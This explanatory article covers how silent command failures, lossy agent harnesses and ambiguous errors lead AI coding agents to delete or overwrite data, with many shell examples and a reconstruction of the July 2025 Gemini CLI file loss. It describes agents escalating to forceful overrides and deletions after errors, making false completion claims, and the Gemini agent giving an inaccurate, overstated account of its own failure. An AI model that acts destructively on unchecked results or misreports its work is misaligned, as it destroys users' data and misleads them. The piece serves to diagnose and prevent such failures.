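# Silent failures and misleading tool output as causes of destructive actions by AI agents

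## How an AI agent learns what its commands did

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. Many agents now work on real computers, where they run shell commands, query databases and send requests to web services. Some have deleted or overwritten data that their users wanted to keep, and one suspected cause is the tool output they read before doing so. An agent can check the state of a disk or database only by reading the text that its tools return. If that text is wrong, incomplete or unclear, a command that seems reasonable can be destructive.

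### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, runs the commands and returns their output. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which draws on building one harness and testing ten others, divides the work into turns and steps. A turn begins when a message sets the agent to work and ends when the harness stops and waits for the next message. A turn can contain many steps. In each step, the harness queries the model once and runs any tools the reply requests. The model's request to run a tool is a tool call, and the result is whatever the harness sends back.

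Suppose a user asks an agent to move a folder of notes into a new archive. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call containing a command, such as one to create the archive folder. The harness checks whether the command may run without the user's approval, starts it as a separate process, waits, collects what it printed and adds that text to the conversation. It then sends the conversation back to the model, which writes the next command. Anthropic's *bash tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes the same cycle and adds that the shell session persists between commands, so a failed change of directory affects where every later command runs.

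The loop usually ends when the model stops calling tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that treats a text reply with no tool call as completion unless the last tool failed or items remain on the agent's to-do list. These rules don't require the agent to check the disk, so it can make a false completion claim, in which it reports that a job is finished but the state of the system shows otherwise.

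### Output, errors and exit codes

A command on a Unix-like system reports through three channels. Standard output carries the data the program produces. Standard error carries error messages, although many programs also print progress and warnings there. The exit code is a number the process returns to whatever started it. A course page from City College of San Francisco gives the example of `cat`, a program that prints files. When the file does not exist, `cat` prints an error message and returns the code 2, which the user sees only by asking for it.

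An exit status of zero means success, and any other number means failure. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash shell manual, explains that this is because there is one way to succeed and many ways to fail. Code 127, for example, means that the shell could not find the command. But programs apply this convention differently. The corresponding page for the basic file and text utilities, GNU's *Exit status*, lists 14 programs that use other values or give 0 and 1 other meanings. The program `test` returns 1 when a condition is false, even though nothing has gone wrong. Zero means only that the program ended in a way its programmer counted as success, which may not be what the agent wanted.

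Web services use three-digit HTTP status codes instead. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s a problem with the request, and those in the 500s a problem at the server. The codes describe how a request ended but are a less reliable guide to what it changed. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built six simulated services that record the hidden outcome of every request. In these services, a 400 (for a renamed field), a 429 (too many requests) and a 503 (service unavailable) all mean that nothing happened. After a 500 or a timeout, the request may or may not have gone through.

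### What the harness passes on

All of this reaches the model only if the harness forwards it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes this role in its definition of a harness, which controls what the model sees and how observations come back. Harnesses differ a good deal in how they do both.

Google's documentation for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, lists the command, the directory, both output streams and the exit code among the returned fields, and recommends checking the error fields and the exit code. The library agent-sdk appends standard error to standard output, cuts the combined text at 30,000 characters and then adds the exit code, so a long output can cause the error messages to be cut while the exit code is kept. open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.tool.bash* merges the two streams from the start. The documentation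 of atloop defines success as an empty standard error and lists no exit code among the returned fields. A command that fails without printing anything therefore counts as a success, and one that succeeds but prints a progress message to standard error could count as a failure.

Harnesses also shorten long output, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. According to Bui, OpenDev replaces a command output of more than 100 characters with a line such as "Command executed (312 lines of output)" and trims errors to 200 characters. It saves outputs above 8,000 characters to a file and gives the model a 500-character preview and the file's path. The agent then sees a warning in the middle of such an output only if it opens the file.

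The amount of output lost this way is rarely known. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured it in an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model read them, and every cut broke the result's JSON, a structured text format that programs use to exchange data. Cutting at a fixed length removes whatever is near the end, so among the cut results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%. The largest prompt filled 5.75% of the model's context, so lack of space was not the problem. Sehgal and colleagues then read the code of seven agent frameworks. One keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and another deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. They found one component that cuts by whole lines and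 discloses the cut.

A harness may also reword a result. Joshi recommends replacing an empty result with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)", because an empty result looks like a failure to a model. This is sensible, but the same sentence can appear after a command that printed nothing because it did nothing. Some errors never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and its documentation page *Errors* separates tool errors, which the model reads, from protocol errors, which it "never sees".

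Findings about an agent therefore apply to its model and harness together. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

### Five kinds of bad signal

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | The operation did not do what the agent asked, but its output signals or suggests success | A copy command ends with code 0 and the new folder is empty |
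| Ambiguous error | The error fits several causes that call for different responses | "Operation not permitted" may point to a wrong file owner or to a deliberate restriction |
| Lost acknowledgement | The action took effect, but the agent received an error or a timeout | A payment goes through and the response disappears on the way back |
| Partial result | Plausible data arrive incomplete or altered, with no error attached | A service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records |
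| Missing state check | Nobody reads the system again to confirm what an action changed | An agent deletes the originals without listing the folder it copied them to |

Researchers use these terms differently. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), the source of the 1,000-record example, sets three conditions for a silent failure: the call appears successful, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nobody discloses the gap. This definition includes partial results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also includes them, defining a silent failure as a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) sorts failures by whether an explicit error appears, and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and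 colleagues, 2026) calls the same contrast signalled and unsignalled. The narrower terms are more useful when data are at stake, because they distinguish a silent failure, after which the system is not in the state the agent expects, from a partial result, after which the system may be in order and only the agent's understanding of it is wrong.

Ambiguous errors are common even in well-run services. Joshi notes that a company hosting a model can return the same status code for an overload that passes in seconds, a rate limit that lasts about a minute, and a used-up quota that resets only at a fixed time. Retrying is the right response to the overload, but it won't work for the used-up quota until the reset.

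The payment example in the table comes from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), which notes that a retry in that case duplicates the action instead of correcting it. An acknowledgement can also be lost in the harness, without any network involved. In Joshi's own harness, a command with a three-second limit was reported as timed out but kept running and finished its work.

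The usual defence is a state check, which programmers also call read-after-write, in which the agent reads the system separately after acting. Li proves that this check has a limit when a write times out and the service cannot recognise a repeated request. The write may never have run, or it may still be on its way, and until it lands every read returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that reliably finishes the job when the write never ran must at some point send it again. If the original is still on its way and the delay is long enough, the agent will also resend it, and the action will happen twice. A known upper bound on the delay would solve this, because the agent could wait that long before reading, but few services document one.

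### Two routes to damage

In the false-success route, a command fails and the agent does not notice. If the command to create the archive folder does nothing but its result looks like success, the agent assumes the folder exists. It then moves the notes there or deletes the originals. Its next command would have been harmless if the folder had existed, so no single command has to look reckless. This is the usual explanation for the loss of a user's files under Gemini CLI in July 2025.

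In destructive escalation, the agent notices that its commands are failing. After a command and a variation of it both return errors, the agent tries something more forceful, such as using a flag to override a refusal, deleting a directory to rebuild it, or resetting the whole database. It may understand the system well enough but choose the wrong remedy. Ambiguous errors can still contribute to the escalation. Joshi lists a harness defect in which the prompt denies that commands run in a sandbox (a restricted environment) while a tool's description mentions one. The agent can then mistake a sandbox refusal for a fault in the machine and try to repair it.

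Evidence for one route therefore does not carry over to the other. If agents overlook wrong values that arrive without an error, that makes false success more likely and leaves open what agents do with errors they have read. Kraishan measured the two abilities separately in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of that 58.8% is probably background noise. Models trained to reason at length noticed faults less often than their sibling models, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. An agent can be worse at noticing and quicker to act. (A changed action is not an escalation, of course; it may be a milder command.)

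The remedies probably differ too. A clearer error message should help an agent that would otherwise miss the failure, but it may do little for one that has already read three clear messages and is about to use the override.

When the acknowledgement of a successful action is lost, the agent sees an error and wrongly infers that the action failed, so it may repeat the action or try to "repair" it. Such cases don't fit neatly into either route.

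### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report, in which a user or a company describes one loss, can establish that a particular route to that loss is possible. How much more it can establish depends on the log. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a run log records what a tool delivered to the model, not what the tool produced, so output lost in between leaves no trace. *Harness or Model?* (2026) had a related gap in its records. It compared output limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes but archived only 2,000-character previews of the results, so nobody could establish afterwards whether the lower limit had ever taken effect.

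A collection of cases suggests how often people report a kind of failure, which may differ from how often it occurs. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in tools for 15 biology resources, but warn that the proportions depend on how they searched for candidates.

Isolating a cause takes an experiment such as fault injection, in which researchers make a tool fail in a chosen way at a chosen point and hold everything else fixed. The results can differ greatly from field data. In the field, Sehgal and colleagues saw their agent do badly on just those faults whose evidence the harness tended to cut. When they reintroduced the cut in a repaired harness, the agent still named the culprit in 15 of 15 runs, against 14 of 15 without the cut, but used 28% more tool calls. Those culprits were also visible by other means, so it remains unclear whether the cut explains the field results.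 *SSCBench* (2026) raises the further complication that two runs with the same fault and outcome may differ in what the agent could have known, because a later tool call may reveal the true state in time, too late or never.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) grade each of an agent's final answers as correct, as an honest failure (the agent gives no result or reports that it could not get one) or as a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent asserts as fact). Their shell tool permits 24 commands, chosen for reading and transforming data, and none of the grades records destroyed files. A high rate of fabrication in such a test makes the false-success route more plausible, because that route starts with a false belief. But a test that scores only answers cannot show whether the agent would then delete something because of that belief.

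## How a failed command can look successful

Shells, file utilities and web services can work as documented and still return what looks like success when the change an agent wanted never happened. The agent can then form a false belief about what is on the disk. The command sequences in this section are constructed examples unless the text names a manual or a user's test as the source.

### Commands that run in the wrong place

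The shell interprets a relative path such as `*.c` from the working directory, the folder in which it is currently running commands. The command `cd` changes that folder. If `cd` fails, a script normally stays in the old folder and runs the next line. *SC2164*, a help page for ShellCheck, a program that finds mistakes in shell scripts, has a two-line example of this. The version here adds a file to show the damage. Someone wants to delete C source files that a program generated, but the folder that should hold them is missing.

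| Command | Output | Exit code | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the script | | | The working directory is `project`, which holds the hand-written `main.c` |
| `cd generated_files` | "No such file or directory" | 1 | The working directory is still `project` |
| `rm -r *.c` | Nothing | 0 | `main.c` is gone |

If the agent sends both lines in one tool call, it gets back the error message from `cd` and the exit code from `rm`, which is 0. By then the file no longer exists. O'Reilly's *Deciding Whether a Command Succeeds*, a recipe for shell programmers, points out that a person typing these commands by hand would see the error from `cd` and not type the `rm`. An agent can do the same if it sends the commands in separate calls instead of batching them to save a step. ShellCheck recommends `cd generated_files || exit`, which ends the script if `cd` fails.

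A failed `cd` is worse in a loop. Suppose a script enters each folder in turn, does some work and returns with `cd ..`. If it fails to enter one folder, `cd ..` takes it a level above where it started, according to ShellCheck. The next `cd` will then probably fail too, and the script moves further and further from the intended folders.

On Windows, `cd` can fail to change the working directory without reporting an error. If an agent on drive C runs `cd D:\archive` at the Command Prompt, the command changes the directory remembered for drive D but leaves the agent on C. According to Microsoft's *cd*, changing the drive as well requires the `/d` option. Microsoft's *Why does each drive have its own current directory?* explains that Windows has only one current directory, and that the Command Prompt creates the appearance of one per drive. The agent sees an empty result, just as it would after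 a successful `cd`. If it then runs `del *.txt`, it deletes the text files in the current folder on C.

The harness can also undo a `cd` that worked. Gemini CLI starts each command as a new process in the project's root folder unless the tool call names another directory. If an agent sends `cd build` and then `rm -r *` in a second call, both commands succeed, but the second empties the whole project. The same two calls would empty only `build` in the persistent session that Anthropic describes for its bash tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the working directory carries over between commands if it is inside the project and resets if it is outside, according to brewpirate's *Shell & Code Execution Tools*, an unofficial reference. Gemini CLI returns the directory in which each command ran, but the agent reads that only after the deletion.

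### One exit code for several commands

Agents often join commands into a single line, and the shell returns one exit code for all of them. GNU's *Lists of Commands* gives the rules. With a semicolon, the shell runs each command in turn and returns the code of the last. So `cp -r notes archive; echo finished` prints "finished" and returns 0 even if the copy failed. A command that ends in `&` runs in the background and returns 0 at once, even if it later fails. If the agent starts a large copy this way and then runs `rm -r notes`, it deletes files that haven't been copied yet. With `&&`, the second command runs only if the first returns 0, which makes `cp -r notes archive && rm -r notes` much safer than the same line with a semicolon.

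A pipeline feeds the output of one command into the next. Its exit code is that of the last command, as GNU's *Pipelines* explains, unless someone has turned on an option called `pipefail`. Take a common way to back up a PostgreSQL database called `shop`:

`pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz`

Here `pg_dump` writes out the contents of the database and `gzip` compresses them. If `pg_dump` is an older version than the database server, it stops with an error and writes no data. `gzip` then compresses the empty input and returns 0. The agent sees a new file with the right name and an exit code of 0, along with `pg_dump`'s error message on standard error if the harness passes it on. The next step in a migration might be `dropdb shop`, which would delete the database and leave only a backup with no data in it. The agent could have noticed the failure by checking the file's size.

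With `pipefail` on, a pipeline returns the exit code of the rightmost command that failed. The Korn shell has had the option since 1998. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks asked for it to be added to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, because most pipelines in scripts need every command to succeed. The standard's maintainers accepted the request, but an agent's shell must still have the option turned on.

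A command's exit code can also be lost when its output is used as part of another command. ShellCheck describes a script that runs a helper to find the folder of a separate system installation, adds `/etc` to the output, and uses `cd` to go there and replace configuration files. If the helper fails and prints nothing, the path becomes `/etc`. The `cd` succeeds, and the script overwrites the configuration of the machine it is running on. ShellCheck advises storing the helper's output in a variable first, so that the script can check the exit code.

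### Errors that someone has switched off

In the backup example, a careful agent could still have read the line on standard error. But agents and programmers often add `2>/dev/null`, which discards standard error, or `|| true`, which makes the exit code 0 even when the command fails. Both have proper uses, such as hiding harmless warnings or letting a script continue after an optional step. With both in place, `cp -r notes archive 2>/dev/null || true` returns no output and exit code 0 whether it copied everything or nothing, so the agent can't tell from the result whether it is safe to run the natural next command, `rm -r notes`.

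Some options suppress the report more subtly. GNU's manual page for `mv`, the Linux command that moves and renames files, lists several that protect existing files at the destination. With `--update=none`, `mv` skips any file whose name is taken and doesn't count that as a failure. Suppose `notes` holds this week's `plan.txt` and `archive` holds last month's. The agent runs `mv --update=none notes/* archive/` and gets no output and an exit code of 0. This week's plan is still in `notes` because the option protected last month's. If the agent then tidies up with `rm -r notes`, it deletes the new plan and keeps the old one. `rmdir notes` would be safer because it removes only empty folders. The variant `--update=none-fail` reports each skipped file and returns an error.

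The older `mv` option `-n` is documented as "silently fail", so the exit code is the only sign that the move failed. Sample code in Anthropic's bash tool documentation returns standard output and standard error without the exit code, so a harness built that way would show the model an empty result. The harness atloop would count the failed move as a success, since it judges commands by standard error. According to a comment in its source code, it does this because many commands return 0 even with errors. That's true, but relying on standard error misses failures like this one, which print nothing.

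### A move that becomes a rename

`mv` does two jobs. With two names, `mv a.txt archive` puts the file into `archive` if that is a folder, and renames the file to `archive` if nothing of that name exists. So if an earlier command failed to create the folder, moving files one at a time goes like this:

| Command | Output and exit code | What `archive` is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `mv a.txt archive` | Nothing, 0 | A file with the contents of `a.txt` |
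| `mv b.txt archive` | Nothing, 0 | A file with the contents of `b.txt`; those of `a.txt` are gone |
| `mv c.txt archive` | Nothing, 0 | A file with the contents of `c.txt`; those of `b.txt` are gone too |

The agent receives three reports of success, but only one file survives because `mv` replaces existing files by default. It prompts for confirmation only if the existing file is write-protected and the command is running at a terminal.

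Moving all three at once is safer because, with several sources, `mv` requires the last name to be an existing folder. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored by frontpage, one user ran `mv a b c ../notexist` and got an error, while another moved a single file to the same missing target and got exit code 0. A wildcard doesn't guarantee this protection, because the shell expands `*.txt` before `mv` starts, and it may match only one file. GNU's *Target directory* warns that even a successful move of one file doesn't prove where the file went, since another program may have created a folder of that name in the meantime. `mv -t archive a.txt` returns an error unless `archive` is an existing folder.

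Windows has two commands for this, with different rules.

| | One file, missing target | Several files, missing target | A file already has the target's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux `mv` | Renames the file | Error, nothing moves | Replaces it, usually without asking |
| Command Prompt `move` | Renames the file | Users disagree; probably an error | Asks first, except in a batch script |
| PowerShell `Move-Item` | Renames the file | Renames the first file, then reports an error | Error, unless the command includes `-Force` |

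Microsoft's page on `move` covers the prompt, which the `COPYCMD` setting can also switch off, but does not describe what happens to a file when the target folder is missing. According to tldr's *move*, a short page of examples, `move` renames the file when the target is not an existing directory. The evidence is only anecdotal for several files selected by a wildcard, the case that matters for the Gemini CLI loss of July 2025. One user in the Hacker News thread reports that the command stops with "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", another reports that it creates the missing folder, and according to the blog post under discussion, each file overwrites the one before. The error is the most likely of the three, because the user quotes an exact message that fits the situation.

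PowerShell's behavior is better documented. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, if the folder `TextFiles` is missing, the command moves the first item to a file called `TextFiles` and then displays an error that the file already exists. A user's test in *Script to copy and move files* gave the same result, with `test.txt` becoming a file named `DoesNotExist`. No data is lost at this point, but the error is misleading to an agent that believes it is moving files into a folder. The obvious way past it is `-Force`, which Microsoft documents as the way to overwrite an existing item. Each later file would then replace the previous one, as on Linux. If the first item is a folder, it takes the missing folder's name and the remaining items move into it, as a programmer found in *Why does Move-Item into a new directory implode the first directory?*. The first folder's original name is lost and its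 contents are mixed with the other items, but nothing is overwritten unless names collide.

An agent can't always tell which of these commands it is running. In PowerShell, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`, and on Windows so is `mv`. According to *Shell 工具 (run_shell_command)* in Gemini CLI 使用手冊, a Chinese edition of Gemini CLI's manual, the tool runs Windows commands through the Command Prompt. According to newer documentation hosted by Mintlify, it uses PowerShell. The same command text can therefore follow different overwriting rules after an update.

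Users in the Hacker News discussion on frontpage report that, on Linux and at the Command Prompt, a slash or backslash at the end of the target produces an error instead of a rename if the folder is missing. This does not work in PowerShell. In another test in *Script to copy and move files*, `Move-Item` gave the first file the missing folder's name even though the target ended in a backslash. JP Software recommends the final backslash for Take Command, its replacement for the Command Prompt, and notes that the command detects the error if it receives the files as one list but not if it receives them one at a time. Bulk renaming can also give several files the same name. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that the agent did not check the number of files or look for duplicate targets.

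### Output that leaves something out

Truncation can also hide an error message that the agent needs to see before it deletes anything. Anthropic's sample code contains one function that places standard error after standard output and another that keeps only the first 100 lines. Suppose a harness uses both, and the agent runs `cp -rv notes /mnt/backup`, which prints a line per file, on a folder of 5,000 files. The backup disk fills up before the last 200 are copied. The agent sees 100 lines about copied files and a note that the output was truncated, but not the error "No space left on device". If it assumes the remaining files were copied too and deletes `notes`, 200 files are lost.

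The note at least gives the agent a reason to look further. Raising the limit only makes the problem rarer, and brewpirate's *Execution Environment* gives Claude Code's default as 30,000 characters and the maximum as 150,000. Truncated listings are risky too, because `ls` sorts by name. In a folder with 400 files named `cache-001.tmp`, `cache-002.tmp` and so on, `thesis.docx` comes last. An agent that sees only the first 100 names could reasonably conclude that the folder contains only temporary files and remove it.

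Web services can return a complete but wrong answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes services that ignore filters with unrecognised names. One of its probes sends `organism=human` to NCBI, a US service for biological data, which expects `human[orgn]` inside the search term. A service that ignores the unknown name returns HTTP 200 and a count for all organisms. Several public research services do this, and some also ignore a correctly named filter if its value contains a typo, such as an invalid date.

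In those tests the agents only counted records, but the same fault would be far more serious before a deletion. A service might have 400 customer records, of which 30 have expired. The agent asks for records with `status=expired`, but the service calls that field `state`, so it ignores the filter and returns all 400 with code 200. The agent then deletes the records individually by ID, and all 400 deletions succeed. It could have caught the mistake by checking the `state` field of a few records, or by repeating the query with a different value, since an unchanged count would suggest that the filter did nothing.

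### A timeout after the change was made

The usual response to a lost acknowledgement is to try again, and that can destroy data. Suppose an agent replaces a program's settings and keeps the old ones as a backup, with this command:

`mv config.json config.bak && cp new.json config.json`

The disk is slow and the harness reports a timeout, but the command keeps running and finishes.

| Moment | `config.json` | `config.bak` |
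|---|---|---|
| Before | Old settings | Does not exist |
| After the first attempt, reported as a timeout | New settings | Old settings |
| After the retry, reported as a success | New settings | New settings |

The retry moves the new settings over the only copy of the old ones. The new settings are now in place, as the agent thinks, but it also mistakenly believes it has a backup.

Reading the two files before retrying would prevent this. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, such a check must examine contents as well as existence, and must allow a third answer besides yes and no. Contents matter because a service can return HTTP 200 after carrying out only part of a request, so an invoice may exist without its amount. The third answer is needed because many databases update copies of their data at slightly different times, so a read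 straight after a write may return the old state. An agent that takes this as proof of failure will repeat an action that worked.

An error can also hide a partial success. When `mv` moves folders to another disk, it copies each one and then deletes the original. According to GNU's manual, if it is moving three folders and the second copy fails, the first is on the new disk and the other two are still on the old one. An agent that reads the error as "nothing moved" might clear the destination to start again, which would delete the only copy of the first folder.

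### When a state check pays

Agents could avoid many of these losses by reading the system before they delete anything, but each check costs time. Whether it is worth it depends on how likely an apparent success is to be false. Let *f* be the probability that a command fails, and *s* the probability that a failure looks successful. If real successes always look successful, the probability that the command failed, given a good report, is

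*q* = *fs* / (*fs* + 1 − *f*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of commands fail (*f* = 0.02) and half of those failures look successful (*s* = 0.5). Out of 10,000 commands, 9,800 succeed and 200 fail, but 100 of the failures look successful. That makes 9,900 reports of success, of which 100 are false, so the chance that a given report is false (*q*) is about 1%. If acting on a false report would destroy 40 hours of work, the expected loss from acting on an unchecked report is about 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, while listing a folder to check takes seconds.

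In general, an agent should check a report of success when *qL* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the report is false, *L* is the time lost by acting on a false report, and *c* is the time the check takes. The least certain input is *s*, the share of failures that look successful, because nobody knows it for agents' commands in general, but its exact value hardly matters in this example. With 40 hours at stake, a ten-second check is worthwhile as long as *q* is above 1 in 14,400. At the same failure rate, *q* exceeds that threshold if even one failure in 290 looks successful.

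A check isn't worth running when there is little to lose. If a recent backup could restore everything in ten minutes, a 1% chance of a false report means an expected loss of six seconds, so a ten-second check takes more time than it saves. Most commands an agent runs risk no more than this, since a mistaken read or a failed test run destroys nothing. Under this rule, an agent therefore checks before a deletion or an overwrite rather than after every command, and the check covers whatever that step relies on. If a deletion relies on 50 earlier reports, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 40%.

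An agent can't rely on a problem becoming visible before it does damage. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of agents working at the command line in *Failure as a Process*. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but visible evidence of failure had not appeared in half the runs until around step 16. These were failures to complete a task, and few may have involved lost data, but a deletion at step 10 would often have come before any warning.

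The rule also uses average probabilities, but the risk is higher than average after a timeout or a strangely empty result. It treats a 1% chance of losing 40 hours as equal to a certain loss of 24 minutes, though many people would give up more than 24 minutes to avoid that risk. It also assumes that the check always finds the failure. If the check finds only a fraction *d* of false successes, the condition becomes *dqL* > *c*, and any false alarms increase *c*.

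A check can catch almost no errors when it shares the fault it is meant to find. After a failed `cd`, a listing with a relative path also reads the wrong folder, and a second query with the same misnamed filter returns the same wrong count. Using a full path, or a query without the filter, makes the check independent of the original mistake. Some tools now run such checks automatically.

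## The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Gemini CLI had destroyed his files, but he later found them at the top level of his C drive. He had explained the loss by saying that a command to create a folder failed, and that the agent did not detect the failure and moved his files to the nonexistent folder, so that each file overwrote the one before. His account became a standard example of the false-success route, but the command probably did create the folder, in the wrong place.

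### What happened in the session

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI*, less than a month before Gupta's session, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates to 21 July. Gupta was a product lead at the security company Cyware, not a developer. He described himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", according to a Mashable report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI model in plain language what to make. Gupta wanted to compare Gemini CLI with Claude Code, and he ran it in `claude-code-experiments`, a folder he had set aside for such tests.

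Gupta filed a bug report, issue 4586 on the code-hosting site GitHub, and attached a transcript. Several people in the front-page Hacker News thread quoted parts of the session. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move all the existing files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". He did not specify where the second folder belonged. The news site WinBuzzer, whose article appears as AI Incident Database's *Report 6120* (2025), took it to be a subfolder of the first. The agent decided to put it beside the first, on the desktop.

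The agent could not rename the folder it was working in, and it told Gupta so. It then proposed to create the new folder and move the files there, starting with this command:

`mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The parent folder, `..`, was the desktop. The command seems to have returned no error. Next came the move:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

According to one commenter, daxfohl, the agent then read the old folder and saw that the files were gone but the subfolders remained. Another, clippyplz, explained that the agent had expected the asterisk to match everything, but the command applies it only to files. The agent then moved the subfolders separately.

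Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. He asked the agent to undo the move, but it couldn't find the files either. One commenter who read the conversation thought the agent was now looking for the new folder inside the old one instead of beside it. If so, that part of the search would have failed even if the new folder had been on the desktop.

### The agent's confession

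The agent then wrote the message that made the case famous. It said that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". According to the agent, the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently", and the later moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It wrote "I have lost your data" and said that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder.

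None of this is evidence of what went wrong, because the agent was working from the same commands and outputs that Gupta could read on his screen, and it had not located the files. Its remark about `mkdir` was a guess, as the word "likely" indicates. It was right that the files were in a place it didn't know, but that didn't justify concluding that there had been an "irreversible failure".

The agent also overstated the constraint it mentioned. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, the tools for listing, reading and searching files work only within the root directory, which is usually the folder where the user started the program. But the agent could also run shell commands, and it had just used them to move files out of that folder. A shell search of the whole C drive for one of the file names might well have found the files.

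The Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether it is worth asking an agent to explain its mistakes. One argued that a model has no insight into its earlier choices and can only play the part of a person explaining them. Another replied that it can still reread a long log faster than its user can, and that this may reveal a bug in the harness, such as an error or other output that never reached the model. A third suggested giving a model a made-up history of actions and asking why it took them, since it will then give reasons for things it never did. An explanation can therefore sound right even if it is unrelated to the cause, but it still has some use as a lead if somebody checks it against the log or the disk.

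The tone of the confession doesn't show how serious the damage was either. Other users in the thread quoted similar language from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro during ordinary programming. In one session, the model wrote "I am beyond embarrassed" and "another inexcusable error" when it had only failed repeatedly to fix a program.

### How a guess became an explanation

In his 25 July blog post, Gupta expanded the agent's guess into a full account. He wrote that `mkdir` had "almost certainly failed" and that the agent had read the result as a success. According to his account, when the agent then ran `move`, Windows gave each file the missing folder's name, and only the last file was left. He considered the agent's basic mistake to be skipping a read-after-write check to confirm that the folder existed.

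In a note in his post, which one reader quoted in the thread, Gupta said that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works and that AI had helped to analyse and write what followed. He invited experts to correct him, and in a later comment he named the systems as Gemini and Claude. The agent's confession was therefore not independent support for Gupta's analysis, since the confession was a model's guess about a log and the same model family had helped to produce his analysis of the same events.

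Readers could spot some errors in the analysis without testing it. It cited Microsoft's documentation of `move` for the renaming behaviour, but at least three readers who followed the link found no mention of it there. Its example also placed the renamed file in the current folder, although the path in the command pointed to the parent folder. Neither error disproves the theory, since `move` does rename a single file in this situation. But nobody seems to have run the commands before the post was published.

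### Why overwriting does not fit

The overwriting theory holds only if `mkdir` failed and the agent received no clear sign of it. But a failed `mkdir` normally produces an error message and a non-zero exit code, and Gemini CLI is supposed to pass both to the agent. Gupta suggested that the large number of possible error codes had confused the agent. One commenter objected that a program only has to check whether the code is zero.

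The first `move` raises a bigger problem, because its result suggests that the target folder existed. The agent was probably using the Command Prompt, since the subfolders were left behind. `move *` moves only files there, while PowerShell's version also moves folders. If the target folder had been missing, the command would most likely have stopped with an error and left every file in place, but Gupta's files did move. One commenter maintained that `move` creates a missing folder, but even then the files would have moved without any overwriting.

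The theory also doesn't explain what happened to the subfolders. If moving the files had left a single file called `anuraag_xyz project`, `move` should have refused to move the subfolders to that name, and they would have stayed in the old folder. But the old folder ended up empty.

Under this theory, one file should also have survived. Clippyplz pointed out that the desktop should then contain a file or folder with the new name, and that the command output in the session shows neither. This counts against any version in which the moves reached the desktop, including one where everything worked as planned.

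Daxfohl at first suspected that the shell tool had deleted the files instead of moving them because the target was outside the project folder. In another comment, he said a move was unlikely to turn into a deletion. He wrote that the files had to be somewhere, perhaps in the root folder, and that he would keep looking.

Gupta later confirmed this in a follow-up on issue 4586, quoted in the Hacker News thread on frontpage, writing that he "did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search". He apologised for the alarm and thanked the user who had raised the matter. He wrote that the agent's replies and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". He still considered the bug valid from a user's point of view, but "not nearly as severe". The retraction is more believable than the original claim because Gupta had good reason to want his first account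 to stand. He didn't say in the comment whether the files were loose in `C:\` or in a folder there, or whether he had checked that all of them had survived.

### How the files could have reached the C drive

The simplest explanation is that both commands succeeded but `..\anuraag_xyz project` did not lead to the desktop. A commenter called Ukv made a similar guess, that the tool reached the project through a link stored elsewhere on the disk, so going up one level from the link led to the wrong parent folder. He imagined the link in Gemini CLI's own program folder, which doesn't match where the files turned up, but a link stored directly under `C:\` would match.

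The harness might also have changed the command on its way to the shell. Windows treats a path that begins with a backslash as starting from the top of the current drive. Programs often put a backslash in front of a quotation mark so that the next program reads it as part of the text, but the Command Prompt does not follow this convention. If that happened here, the shell would have received something equivalent to this:

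`\..\anuraag_xyz project`

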